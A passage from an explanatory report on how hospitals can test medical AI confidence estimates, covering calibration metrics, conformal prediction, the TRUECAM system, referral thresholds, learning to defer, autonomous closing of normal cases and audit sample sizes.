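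Finally, a user can ask a chat model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities users can't see, but the model generates the number like any other text, and nothing makes it match the model's error rate. In Byun and colleagues' tests, stated confidence was worse calibrated than the 20-answer method, and asking the model to reason step by step made little difference.

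An estimate may also depend more on the question than on the scan. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compared nine confidence estimators on five vision-language models. They replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and looked at the answers that stayed the same. In the largest of their three question sets, only one estimator, which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, gave those answers lower confidence.

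### Comparing confidence with results

Suppose a model gives one diagnosis for each of 100 skin lesions, with a confidence estimate. To check its calibration, an evaluator sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The numbers in this reliability table are invented:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
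|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10–20% | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 20–30% | 4 | 25% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 30–40% | 5 | 35% | 2 | 40% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 40–50% | 5 | 45% | 2 | 40% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 50–60% | 6 | 55% | 3 | 50% | 5 | 0.30 |
| 60–70% | 10 | 65% | 6 | 60% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 70–80% | 10 | 75% | 6 | 60% | 15 | 1.50 |
| 80–90% | 20 | 85% | 14 | 70% | 15 | 3.00 |
| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 32 | 80% | 15 | 6.00 |
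| Total | 100 | 77.3% | 66 | 66% | | 11.80 |

The model is most overconfident in the highest confidence bands, which matter most to a hospital that wants to skip reviews. In the top band, its average confidence would correspond to two errors in 40 answers, but it made eight.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this table to one number. As *An Explainable and Fair AI Tool for PCOS Risk Assessment* (2025) defines it, the evaluator multiplies the gap in each band by that band's share of the answers, ignoring whether the gap is up or down, and adds the results:

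ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here the ECE is 11.8 percentage points. Zero is the best possible score, but even a perfectly calibrated model rarely achieves it on a small test. The 30–40% band has only five answers, so its accuracy can be 20% or 40% but never 35%. In simulations described in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), the ECE was above zero even for a model that used the true probabilities. The ECE is also less reliable for very overconfident models, because nearly all their answers fall into the top band. Byun and colleagues therefore prefer a version that puts the same number of answers in each band.

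The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bands, and a lower score is better. A correct answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. If a model gives four answers at 90% confidence and three are correct, its Brier score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 4 = 0.21.

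### Calibration does not tell right answers from wrong ones

Two hypothetical models each get eight out of ten diagnoses right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 80%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check because it is the same for all of them. Model B gives its eight correct answers a confidence of 95% and its two wrong answers 20%. Its ECE is 8 points, because its confidence is too low for the correct answers and too high for the wrong ones. But a hospital that reviewed only Model B's two low-confidence answers would catch both errors.

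The Brier score does reflect this difference, at 0.16 for model A and 0.01 for model B. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures it more directly. Applied to confidence, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, no better than random guessing, and model B scores 1.

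Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. If two diagnoses have raw scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 95% without scaling. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 82%. The developer chooses the temperature whose probabilities best fit a set of labelled cases kept out of training. Scaling changes the model's confidence but not which diagnosis it ranks first.

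Platt scaling is a similar method that can also shift every score up or down. When Byun and colleagues applied it to stated confidence, the ECE fell from 24.3 to 3.8 points on questions with a fixed choice of answers and from 41.9 to 4.2 on open questions. The AUROC didn't change, because rescaling leaves the answers in the same order. To improve the order, the researchers had to add new information, a measure of whether each answer was grounded in the image. This raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 points on a 100-point scale.

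A hospital that wants to skip some reviews cares most about errors among the most confident answers, which neither the ECE nor the AUROC measures directly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated how many answers a hospital could accept unreviewed while keeping the error rate below a limit with 95% certainty. For the three most accurate models on a set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI, a hospital using the best estimators could accept about half the answers, but only if the limit was 20%. With a limit of 5%, it could not accept any answers, whichever estimator it used.

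### Errors that an average can hide

A reliability table can look perfect for a whole hospital even when the model's confidence is wrong for some of its patients. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence. It is correct on 828 of 900 images (92%) from an old scanner, but on only 72 of 100 from a new one. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct, which matches the model's confidence exactly, but patients on the new scanner face an error rate of 28% instead of 10%. The same can happen with a rare disease or a small group of patients.

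The new scanner is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built or tuned on and those it now receives. The images can change, as they do here, or the mix of diseases can. If Maccabi's biopsy software gave each flag a confidence of 89%, that figure would be well calibrated for its test cases but far too high in screening, where cancer is less common and only 11% of flags would be right.

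### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer and guarantees how often, on average, the set will include the correct one. It works with any model. Suppose a hospital will accept a set that misses the correct diagnosis in 5% of cases. It collects 99 calibration cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training, then follows these steps:

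1. For each calibration case, compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the correct diagnosis fits the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If that probability was 0.97, the score is 0.03.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 95th as the cut-off. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose this score is 0.88.
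3. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and keep those at or below 0.88. This means keeping every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

If the model gives a patient a 94% probability of adenocarcinoma, 4% of squamous cell carcinoma and 2% of small cell cancer, the set contains only adenocarcinoma. If the probabilities are 61%, 33% and 6%, the set contains the first two diagnoses, and a pathologist has to decide between them.

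If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

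The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new scanner breaks this assumption. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues tested conformal prediction on prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). On 794 biopsies from the laboratory and scanners used in training, the AI alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction at a 99.9% confidence level, it made one error and left 175 biopsies (22%) for a person to decide.

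The researchers then trained the AI on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides that they had scanned on both that machine and a second one. The error rate stayed within its limit on the first scanner but exceeded it on the second, even though the tissue was identical. They needed only 49 cases to detect the change. For two outside hospitals, where both the laboratory and the scanner differed, 10 and 12 cases were enough.

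Confidence estimates can become even less reliable when the patient population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney disease models whose prediction sets should have included the right answer for 90% of patients but did so for only 22–25% in a new population.

Even without such a change, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested it on images of seven skin conditions. The sets met their overall target but included the correct diagnosis too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles. Calibrating separately for each disease or patient group would fix this, but a hospital may not have enough cases of a rare disease to calibrate on.

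Conformal prediction with a 95% target does not guarantee that a set with only one diagnosis has a 95% chance of being correct. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a test for one disease with a 90% target. The software could meet the target by returning both possible answers for 90 out of 100 patients and a single answer, always wrong, for the other 10. Real models do much better, but only because their confidence already separates easy cases from hard ones. A hospital that plans to act on single answers should directly measure how often they are wrong.

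### TRUECAM: combining several checks

Conformal prediction fails on unfamiliar images, so it makes sense to remove those first. TRUECAM, a system for adding such safeguards to an existing pathology model, does this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on slides of lung tissue in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, a preprint of the study that *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in June 2026. The models had to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer, which doctors treat differently.

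The data came from two American collections, one with 941 slides and the other with 1,306 slides from 416 patients. To test the model on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers added 698 slides from 631 patients with cancers of other organs. Most of these patients had bladder cancer, which can closely resemble some lung cancers.

TRUECAM first discards uninformative tissue. Software cuts each slide into small tiles, often thousands, and normal training gives every tile the diagnosis of the whole slide, even if the tile shows healthy tissue. The researchers used SNGP to represent the tiles and sorted them into a cluster of mostly adenocarcinoma, a cluster of mostly squamous cell carcinoma, and a mixed cluster. They removed the mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of the training tiles, and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose by 2.83% on the first collection and 8.05% on the second, whereas removing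 the same number of tiles at random lowered accuracy. A pathologist who examined two slides without seeing the model's output found that the ambiguous areas were mostly inflamed lung, connective tissue and dead tissue.

The next step is to find slides that the model should not classify at all. TRUECAM caught 92.9% of slides from other organs at a setting where 95% of the slides it flagged really were from other organs. Without this check, coverage, the share of sets that include the correct diagnosis, fell from the intended 95% to 47.8% when half the slides were lung cancers and half were other cancers. This drop is expected because a choice between two lung cancers cannot include the right answer for a bladder cancer.

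TRUECAM's filter would have to reject 39% of the lung slides to catch 99% of the foreign ones. The researchers instead accepted that some foreign slides would get through and widened the conformal sets to allow for them, which sends more cases to pathologists.

When a set contains both lung cancers, TRUECAM abstains and leaves the case to a pathologist. With a 95% coverage target, it abstained on about 15 patients, and the number with a wrong diagnosis fell from 14 to fewer than four. The original model's 14 errors were about 16% of patients, so the test group had roughly 90 people, and about one in six went to a pathologist. The share of patients with a wrong diagnosis fell by 72.0%, to about 4%, with this target and by 93.8%, to about 1%, with a 99% target.

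These rates include patients for whom the software gave no definite answer. In a version without tile removal, 1.9% of the definite answers were wrong at the 99% target, almost twice the 1% a reader might expect. Mehrtens and colleagues describe this problem with single-answer sets. The 1.9% is still far below the 12.5% error rate of the same model without conformal prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also applied TRUECAM to four foundation models, which are large models trained on many kinds of slides. These made fewer errors to begin with and abstained less often. Low classification probabilities were the best way to spot foreign slides with the older, specialised network, but distance from the training data worked better for two of the foundation models.

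Vanderbilt Health reports that the journal version adds slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and tests on breast, brain and kidney cancers. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the work, also mentions a test with 46 classes of cancer. That test matters because abstention is very easy to define when there are only two classes. No pathologists worked with the system in the preprint, so the study shows how many errors the software avoided but not how many pathologists would have made on the cases it left to them.

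### Two tests of stated confidence

Hospitals can use chat models without building a system like TRUECAM, so it would be convenient if the confidence these models state were good enough for deciding which cases people review. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested this on brain MRI. They gave eight vision-language models 3,888 single image slices and asked the models to say whether each slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and to give their confidence from 0 to 100. The slices included 1,206 from 150 patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers.

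The models were poor at the task, and their confidence did not reflect this. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, missed more than half the abnormal slices while stating an average confidence of 95%. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which a model would be wrong on at most 5% of the slices from a group of glioma patients. They found none for any model, even though they could choose the threshold after seeing the answers. When they allowed 10% errors, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%.

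Confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether the answer was right. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no abnormality, its average confidence was 90.5% whether it was right or wrong.

This also made confidence look useful or harmful depending on the patients. Among glioma patients, 70% of the slices were abnormal and "yes" was usually right, so for this model higher confidence went with correct answers. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, and the relationship reversed. The researchers calculated that if only 10% of the patients' slices were abnormal, the share of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers that were wrong would rise from 17% to 81%. Temperature scaling could not fix this, because it would leave the slices in the same order of confidence.

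The study may somewhat understate the models' performance. The correct answers came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of scan, and an outlined abnormality might not be visible on the single slice a model received. But when the researchers retested four of the models on large abnormalities and on normal slices far from any outline, no threshold met the 5% limit. All eight models were small enough to run on local hardware, so larger commercial models could do better.

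Stated confidence did better in a study of lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of each of 955 nodules instead of the image. The description listed the nodule's size, position and eight features that radiologists had rated, such as how sharp its edges were. The best of five models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, distinguished benign from malignant nodules with an AUROC of 0.907.

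The researchers applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence, fitting it on one group of patients and testing it on another. This cut the ECE from 8.5 to 4.2 points. If the corrected probability of cancer was at least 78% or at most 22%, the system kept the language model's answer. Otherwise, the case went to a specialised image model rather than to a person. The system used the language model's answer in 76.5% of cases. The combined system was right in 86.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% for the language model alone and 85.1% for the image model alone.

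Calibration did little for accuracy, lowering the Brier score only from 0.1239 to 0.1230. Its main effect was to raise the share of cases the language model kept at the same cut-off, which had been 65.5%. Islam and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the combined error rate. This limit averaged 21.9% across the five test groups, compared with a measured error of 13.1%. The formula assumes a threshold chosen in advance, but the researchers chose theirs using results that included the test cases, so the limit is less reliable than it appears.

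The task was also easier than real triage. Radiologists had already found and described every nodule, and the researchers left out nodules with a middling cancer rating, where a good confidence estimate matters most. They checked the model's answers against radiologists' ratings of how likely cancer was, not biopsy results. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's stated confidence can help when the model is already good at the task and someone has corrected its confidence numbers using similar cases. Neither study supports using a chatbot's stated confidence without that correction.

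### What to check before buying

A hospital should see the following evidence before it lets a confidence number affect any patient's care:

1. A plain statement of whether the number is a risk score or a confidence estimate, and of how the software computes it.
2. Results on the hospital's own recent cases, with reliable diagnoses and with the ambiguous cases left in. Nobody should have used these cases to train the model or adjust its confidence.
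3. A reliability table that gives the number of cases in each band, along with the Brier score and the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.
4. The error rate among the answers that staff would no longer check, with its margin of error. Even if a test finds no errors, it takes 59 independent cases to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 5%.
5. A count of independent patients as well as images. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated five models' answers to the same question as independent, the share that seemed safe to accept rose from 6.0% to 26.9% for one estimator, and the resulting threshold exceeded its error limit.
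6. Separate results for each scanner, important disease and patient group. If a group is too small to test, people should keep reviewing its cases.
7. A test with images that the software should reject, such as the wrong organ or a badly stained slide, and a count of the good images it rejects by mistake.
8. Evidence for the threshold at this hospital, not just the vendor's default. A fixed cut-off of 80% confidence let through more than 20% errors in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, estimator and question set in which Khanmohammadi and colleagues found any answers above it.
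9. A plan to repeat these tests whenever the scanner, the staining method, the software version or the mix of patients changes.

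## Setting the thresholds that send cases to people

Once a hospital has tested a model's confidence estimate, it has to choose a threshold, the score below which a case goes to a person. A high threshold sends most cases to people and saves little time, while a low one leaves more of the model's errors uncorrected. The right setting depends on how much harm an error would do, how often a reviewer would correct it and how much the review would cost.

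### When a review is worth its cost

A hospital should review a case when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

chance that the model is wrong × chance that review corrects the error × harm avoided > cost of review

The harm of an error and the cost of a review need a common unit, and the simplest is the cost of one review. Suppose a laboratory would do 500 extra reviews to prevent one missed cancer, and its pathologists correct 80% of the errors they review. If the model calls a biopsy normal with 99% confidence, the chance of a missed cancer is 1%. The expected benefit of a review is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 500, or four times its cost, so a pathologist should look at the slide. At 99.9% confidence, the benefit is only 0.4 times the cost, and the laboratory can skip the review. The break-even point is a 0.25% chance of error, or 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500). For a minor error that is worth only 10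 reviews to prevent, the break-even point is 12.5%.

Reviewers can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If they wrongly change 1% of correct normal results, and each false alarm does as much harm as 20 reviews cost, then reviewing a correct normal result adds an expected loss equal to the cost of 0.2 reviews. This raises the break-even point from 0.25% to about 0.3%.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this reasoning to a 1970 paper by Chow, in which a classifier gives no answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for not answering. Hospitals may be reluctant to put a number on the harm of a missed cancer. They can instead set a maximum error rate and let the model handle as many cases as possible within it, although choosing a limit of 1% rather than 0.1% still implies such a number.

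Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, which is one reason to test calibration first. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class does better.

### Separate thresholds for normal and abnormal results

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a two-threshold rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient, long before medicine had AI readers. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor treats without further testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

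An AI reader can use the same scheme, with a person's review in place of the test. The AI's result is accepted as normal if the score is below the lower threshold and as abnormal if it is above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. The thresholds are not symmetrical because the two kinds of error differ in seriousness. With the figures above and a calibrated risk score, the laboratory would accept a normal result when the risk of cancer was below 0.25%. A false alarm counts as much as 20 reviews, so the laboratory would accept an abnormal result when the risk was above about 94%. In practice, a pathologist would still confirm a cancer before anyone treated it, so a score above the upper threshold usually triggers an alert or a faster reading.

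In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this scheme on German mammograms. The model closed examinations it classified as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist read the uncertain ones without seeing the model's output. A safety net covered examinations the model classified as abnormal with high confidence. PRAIM later used this method, called decision referral. Vara funded the 2022 study and employed several of its authors.

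The researchers set 16 pairs of thresholds on development data, then tested them on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other screening sites. These are three of the pairs:

| Reader or thresholds | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly closed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Lower threshold set to miss 1% of cancers, upper set to flag 5% of normal examinations | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |
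| Lower set to miss 3%, upper set to flag 2% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Lower set to miss 5%, upper set to flag 1% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist, but the middle pair of thresholds achieved higher sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist. It did so because the model was more accurate than radiologists on the examinations it was confident about. The other two pairs each gave up some sensitivity or some specificity, so a programme has to choose between finding more cancers and recalling fewer healthy women.

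The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every normal result and every alert. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than half the alerts they saw. The only cancers in the data were also ones that double reading had found, so the study could not measure how well the AI or the radiologists would do on cancers that both human readers had missed.

### Plotting errors against the share of cases the model handles

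A risk–coverage curve shows what share of cases the model would handle at each possible confidence threshold, and how often it would be wrong on them. An evaluator sorts the test cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, lets the model handle the first 10%, then 20% and so on, and calculates the error rate among the handled cases each time. If the model tends to be more confident when it is right, the error rate starts near zero and rises to the model's overall error rate when it handles every case.

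Two models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with a pair of networks whose probabilities were averaged. On 917 images of single cervical cells, the single network was right 96.6% of the time and the pair 97.3%. The single network made its first error after handling 18.3% of the images, and the pair after 72.8%. But one image determines where the first error falls. The curve also treats all errors alike, so it doesn't show that the pair missed more abnormal cells than the single network did (14 compared with 10).

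The error rate also depends on the denominator. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports errors among the cases the model handles both as a share of those cases and as a share of all cases. If a model handles 500 of 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong, the first figure is 2% and the second is 1%. Counting only the dangerous errors is more useful to a hospital. *CURA* (2026), a study of models that predict outcomes such as death, plots missed events per 1,000 patients against the share of patients the model handles.

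A model can handle the planned share of cases and still miss many cancers. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that would let a model handle about 90% of patients. On 811 other patients, a third of whom had cancer, it handled 90.6%. It passed the remaining 76 to people, including 44 with cancer, but it called another 46 patients with cancer benign and did not pass them on. The model missed more cancers than it sent for review because the researchers had chosen the threshold to control workload rather than missed cancers.

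Raising the confidence threshold can raise the error rate among the cases left to the model. Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 answers right at 90–95% confidence, but only 90 of 100 right above 95%. Moving the threshold from 90% to 95% would raise the error rate from 6.5% to 10%. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. A hospital can check this condition by comparing accuracy across confidence bands in its own test cases.

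Doku argues that confidence is most useful when a model's uncertainty comes from having too little data, and that it can fail when something the model does not observe has changed. In one test on film ratings, confidence depended on how many past ratings were available. This worked for new users. On later ratings, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions helped, but discarding more made the remaining ones worse. Disagreement among five models was a better guide. A laboratory that changed its staining method could have the same problem if its model's confidence depended on the number of similar past cases.

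A weak model must send most cases to people to reach high accuracy, even when its more confident answers are more often right. Doku also tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, and it was right on only 34.8% of them overall. Its accuracy rose with every increase in the threshold, but it reached 98.6% only when it left more than 99% of the stays to people.

### A worked example with 10,000 biopsies

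A safety net also needs a threshold, which determines how many alerts it raises. Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 biopsies, 800 of which show disease. The first reader finds 776 and misses 24. An AI then checks the 9,224 biopsies that the reader called normal, which are the 9,200 healthy ones and the 24 misses.

If the AI has 95% sensitivity and its errors are independent of the reader's, it flags about 23 of the 24 misses. Independence means that a biopsy the reader missed is no harder for the AI than any other diseased biopsy. With 95% specificity, the AI also flags 5% of the 9,200 healthy biopsies, which is 460 false alerts.

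The reader's and the AI's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a tiny or unusual cancer can be hard for both to detect. Suppose the AI flags only 12 of the 24 cancers the reader missed. If it also flags 748 of the 776 the reader found, its overall sensitivity is still 95%. The overall sensitivity a vendor reports therefore does not show how many of the reader's misses the AI would catch.

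A stricter threshold might give 85% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If errors are independent, the AI would then flag about 20 of the misses and raise 92 false alerts.

| AI | Missed cases flagged | False alerts | Reviews per missed case flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity, independent errors | 23 | 460 | 21 |
| The same, but half the reader's misses also escape the AI | 12 | 460 | 39 |
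| 85% sensitivity, 99% specificity, independent errors | 20 | 92 | 6 |

If errors are independent, the looser setting flags two or three more missed cases but requires about 370 more reviews. If preventing a miss is worth 500 reviews and pathologists correct 80% of the flagged misses, the looser setting is slightly better. But if its many false alerts made pathologists less attentive, so that they corrected fewer than 75% of the misses it flagged, the stricter setting would be better. A laboratory therefore needs to measure how its staff respond to alerts as well as how accurate the AI is.

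The example assumes that the first reader raises no false alarms, that the correct diagnosis is always clear, and that every missed case matters equally. It also ignores any other check that might have caught the misses. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports that, among 3,902 emergency examinations for bleeding inside the skull, the first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one algorithm flagged. A second radiologist found 16 of them, so the AI would have added eight in a department that already used double reading.

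### Ordering the queue and handling an overflow

After the threshold selects cases for review, someone must decide which to read first. Suppose three head scans are waiting, with a 97%, 50% and 4% chance of a bleed. Sorting by urgency puts the 97% scan first because that patient probably needs treatment now. Sorting by uncertainty puts the 50% scan first and the 97% scan last, because the model's answer on the 97% scan has the smallest chance of being wrong, 3%. Urgency matters even in a queue of only uncertain cases, since more than half the patients in the breast ultrasound queue had cancer.

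Changing the order in which people review cases doesn't help for long if cases arrive faster than they can be reviewed. A team that receives 120 cases a day but can review only 100 will have 200 waiting after ten working days, which is two full days of work. The hospital then has to add reviewers, send fewer cases for review or accept longer waits.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds waiting to the cost rule. In its model, reviewing a case takes staff time and delays later cases. The system defers a case (passes it to a person) only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of review and delay. Suppose an error costs 100 units and a review costs 5. When nobody is waiting, the system defers any answer with less than a 95% chance of being right. If the backlog adds a delay cost of 15, the cut-off falls to 80%, so an answer with a 90%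 chance of being right goes out unreviewed. When the queue is full, all answers go out unreviewed.

This minimises the total cost in the model, but it would make a patient's safety check depend on how busy the hospital was that day. For serious diagnoses, a hospital could instead hold the result until a reviewer is free.

Reviewers may also become less accurate as the day goes on. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical number. Their system uses the number of cases a person has already handled to decide whether to send another. It outperformed methods that assume constant human accuracy, but the tests simulated fatigue with a formula instead of measuring it in people.

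Another risk is that a system sends most of the hard cases to the most accurate expert. AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* describes a method from the University of Surrey and Monash University that limits how many cases each expert receives. The researchers tested the method on colon tissue images read by three pathologists, and it remained accurate when 70% of their readings were missing from the training data.

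### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for how likely the person is to be wrong. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of misreading a blurred X-ray, but radiologists misread such images 25% of the time. Sending it to a radiologist would take time and make an error more likely. On another image, the model has a 5% chance of error and a radiologist only 1%, so a radiologist's reading could be worthwhile even though the model is fairly confident.

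Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison from past cases, using the errors of both the model and people. If the person decides alone, the cost rule becomes:

(model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × harm of an error > cost of review

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes an early medical version, CoDoC, from Google DeepMind and Google Research. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, but not the image. It uses these to learn the scores at which the model has been more accurate than clinicians. It then accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and leaves the cases in between to a clinician.

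On a set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual clinical process, without missing any additional cancers. In simulations, it reduced the cases clinicians had to read by two-thirds. All the results came from past readings, so they do not show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them. CoDoC is easy to set up because it typically needs only a few hundred training cases, but so few cases may include hardly any confident errors by the diagnostic model for CoDoC to learn from.

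In September 2026, researchers at Oxford added a third choice to using the AI alone or a clinician alone, in which the clinician reads the case with the AI's advice. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Across 14 possible findings, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A system that chose among the three was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. Without the third choice, the best version was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

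The system did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, so the whole gain could have come from a fixed choice for each finding, such as always using the AI for one and a guided radiologist for another, without identifying difficult patients. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers had to pool their answers, and the results do not show how the system would work with any individual radiologist. The third choice also helped on two larger sets of X-rays, but the researchers had to simulate both the AI's and the guided radiologists' answers for those.

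### Letting the AI close confident cases

The cost rule implies that people should stop reading cases the model is very unlikely to get wrong. The potential saving is largest where most results are normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that 1–20% of chest X-rays show disease and suggests that reading so many normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss abnormal ones.

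Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that checking every AI answer adds to clinicians' work, can bias their judgement and can leave them liable for errors they had no good way to detect. The paper proposes three routes: the AI decides alone, the clinician decides alone, or the clinician decides with the AI's help. The choice depends on confidence as well as the patient's history, the seriousness of the decision and the known weaknesses of the AI and of people.

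Their example is COBIx, software that reads biopsies of the large bowel, 30–40% of which are normal. Two of the authors co-founded a company called Histofy, and one of them led the study that developed COBIx. The proposed process has four steps:

1. The software checks the slide and sends it to a pathologist if it is out of focus, has too little tissue or includes tissue from outside the colon.
2. A pathologist also reads the biopsy if the patient's history suggests a disease that COBIx has not learned. One example is graft-versus-host disease, which can follow a transplant.
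3. COBIx classifies the remaining biopsies. A pathologist reads every abnormal or uncertain one.
4. If COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal, the system checks the report of the endoscopy, in which a doctor viewed the bowel with a camera. If that was also normal, the AI issues the result alone. If it was abnormal, a pathologist reads the biopsy.

The last step improves on confidence alone because the endoscopy is a separate source of evidence. The AI could wrongly close a cancer case only if both it and the doctor who looked at the bowel missed the cancer.

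The share of time saved would be smaller than the share of cases closed, because normal cases are usually the quickest to read. If the AI closed 40 of 100 biopsies, and those 40 would have taken one minute each while the other 60 took four minutes each, it would save only 14% of the reading time. Jia and colleagues also warn that trainees learn from simple cases, and that pathologists who rarely see normal tissue might begin to overdiagnose disease.

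The main objection is that the AI's confident errors go into the patient's record without anyone reviewing them, so the system cannot learn from them. Saketos and colleagues point out that accepting an answer doesn't show whether it was right, so a system that overestimates its accuracy may stop collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their method therefore assumes accuracy is low until enough reviewed cases show otherwise.

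### What an audit can prove

To find confident errors before patients develop symptoms, a hospital can have people read a random sample of the cases the AI closed. Suppose they check 3,000 and find no missed disease. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. If it closes 100,000 cases a year this way, it could still be missing up to 100 patients with disease.

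When an audit finds no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked approximates the highest plausible miss rate. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without a miss. If the audit of 3,000 cases found one miss, the highest plausible rate would rise to about 1.6 per 1,000, and two misses would raise it to 2.1. These figures assume that the auditors notice every miss. If they noticed only 80%, finding none in 3,000 cases would still leave a highest plausible rate of about 1.25 per 1,000.

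An audit of this size could easily give false reassurance. In the Córdoba screening trial, the AI closed about 19,900 examinations, including 11 with cancers that double reading found. Radiologists auditing a random 3,000 of these examinations would have had about a one in six chance of finding none of those cancers, even if they recognised every one in their sample.

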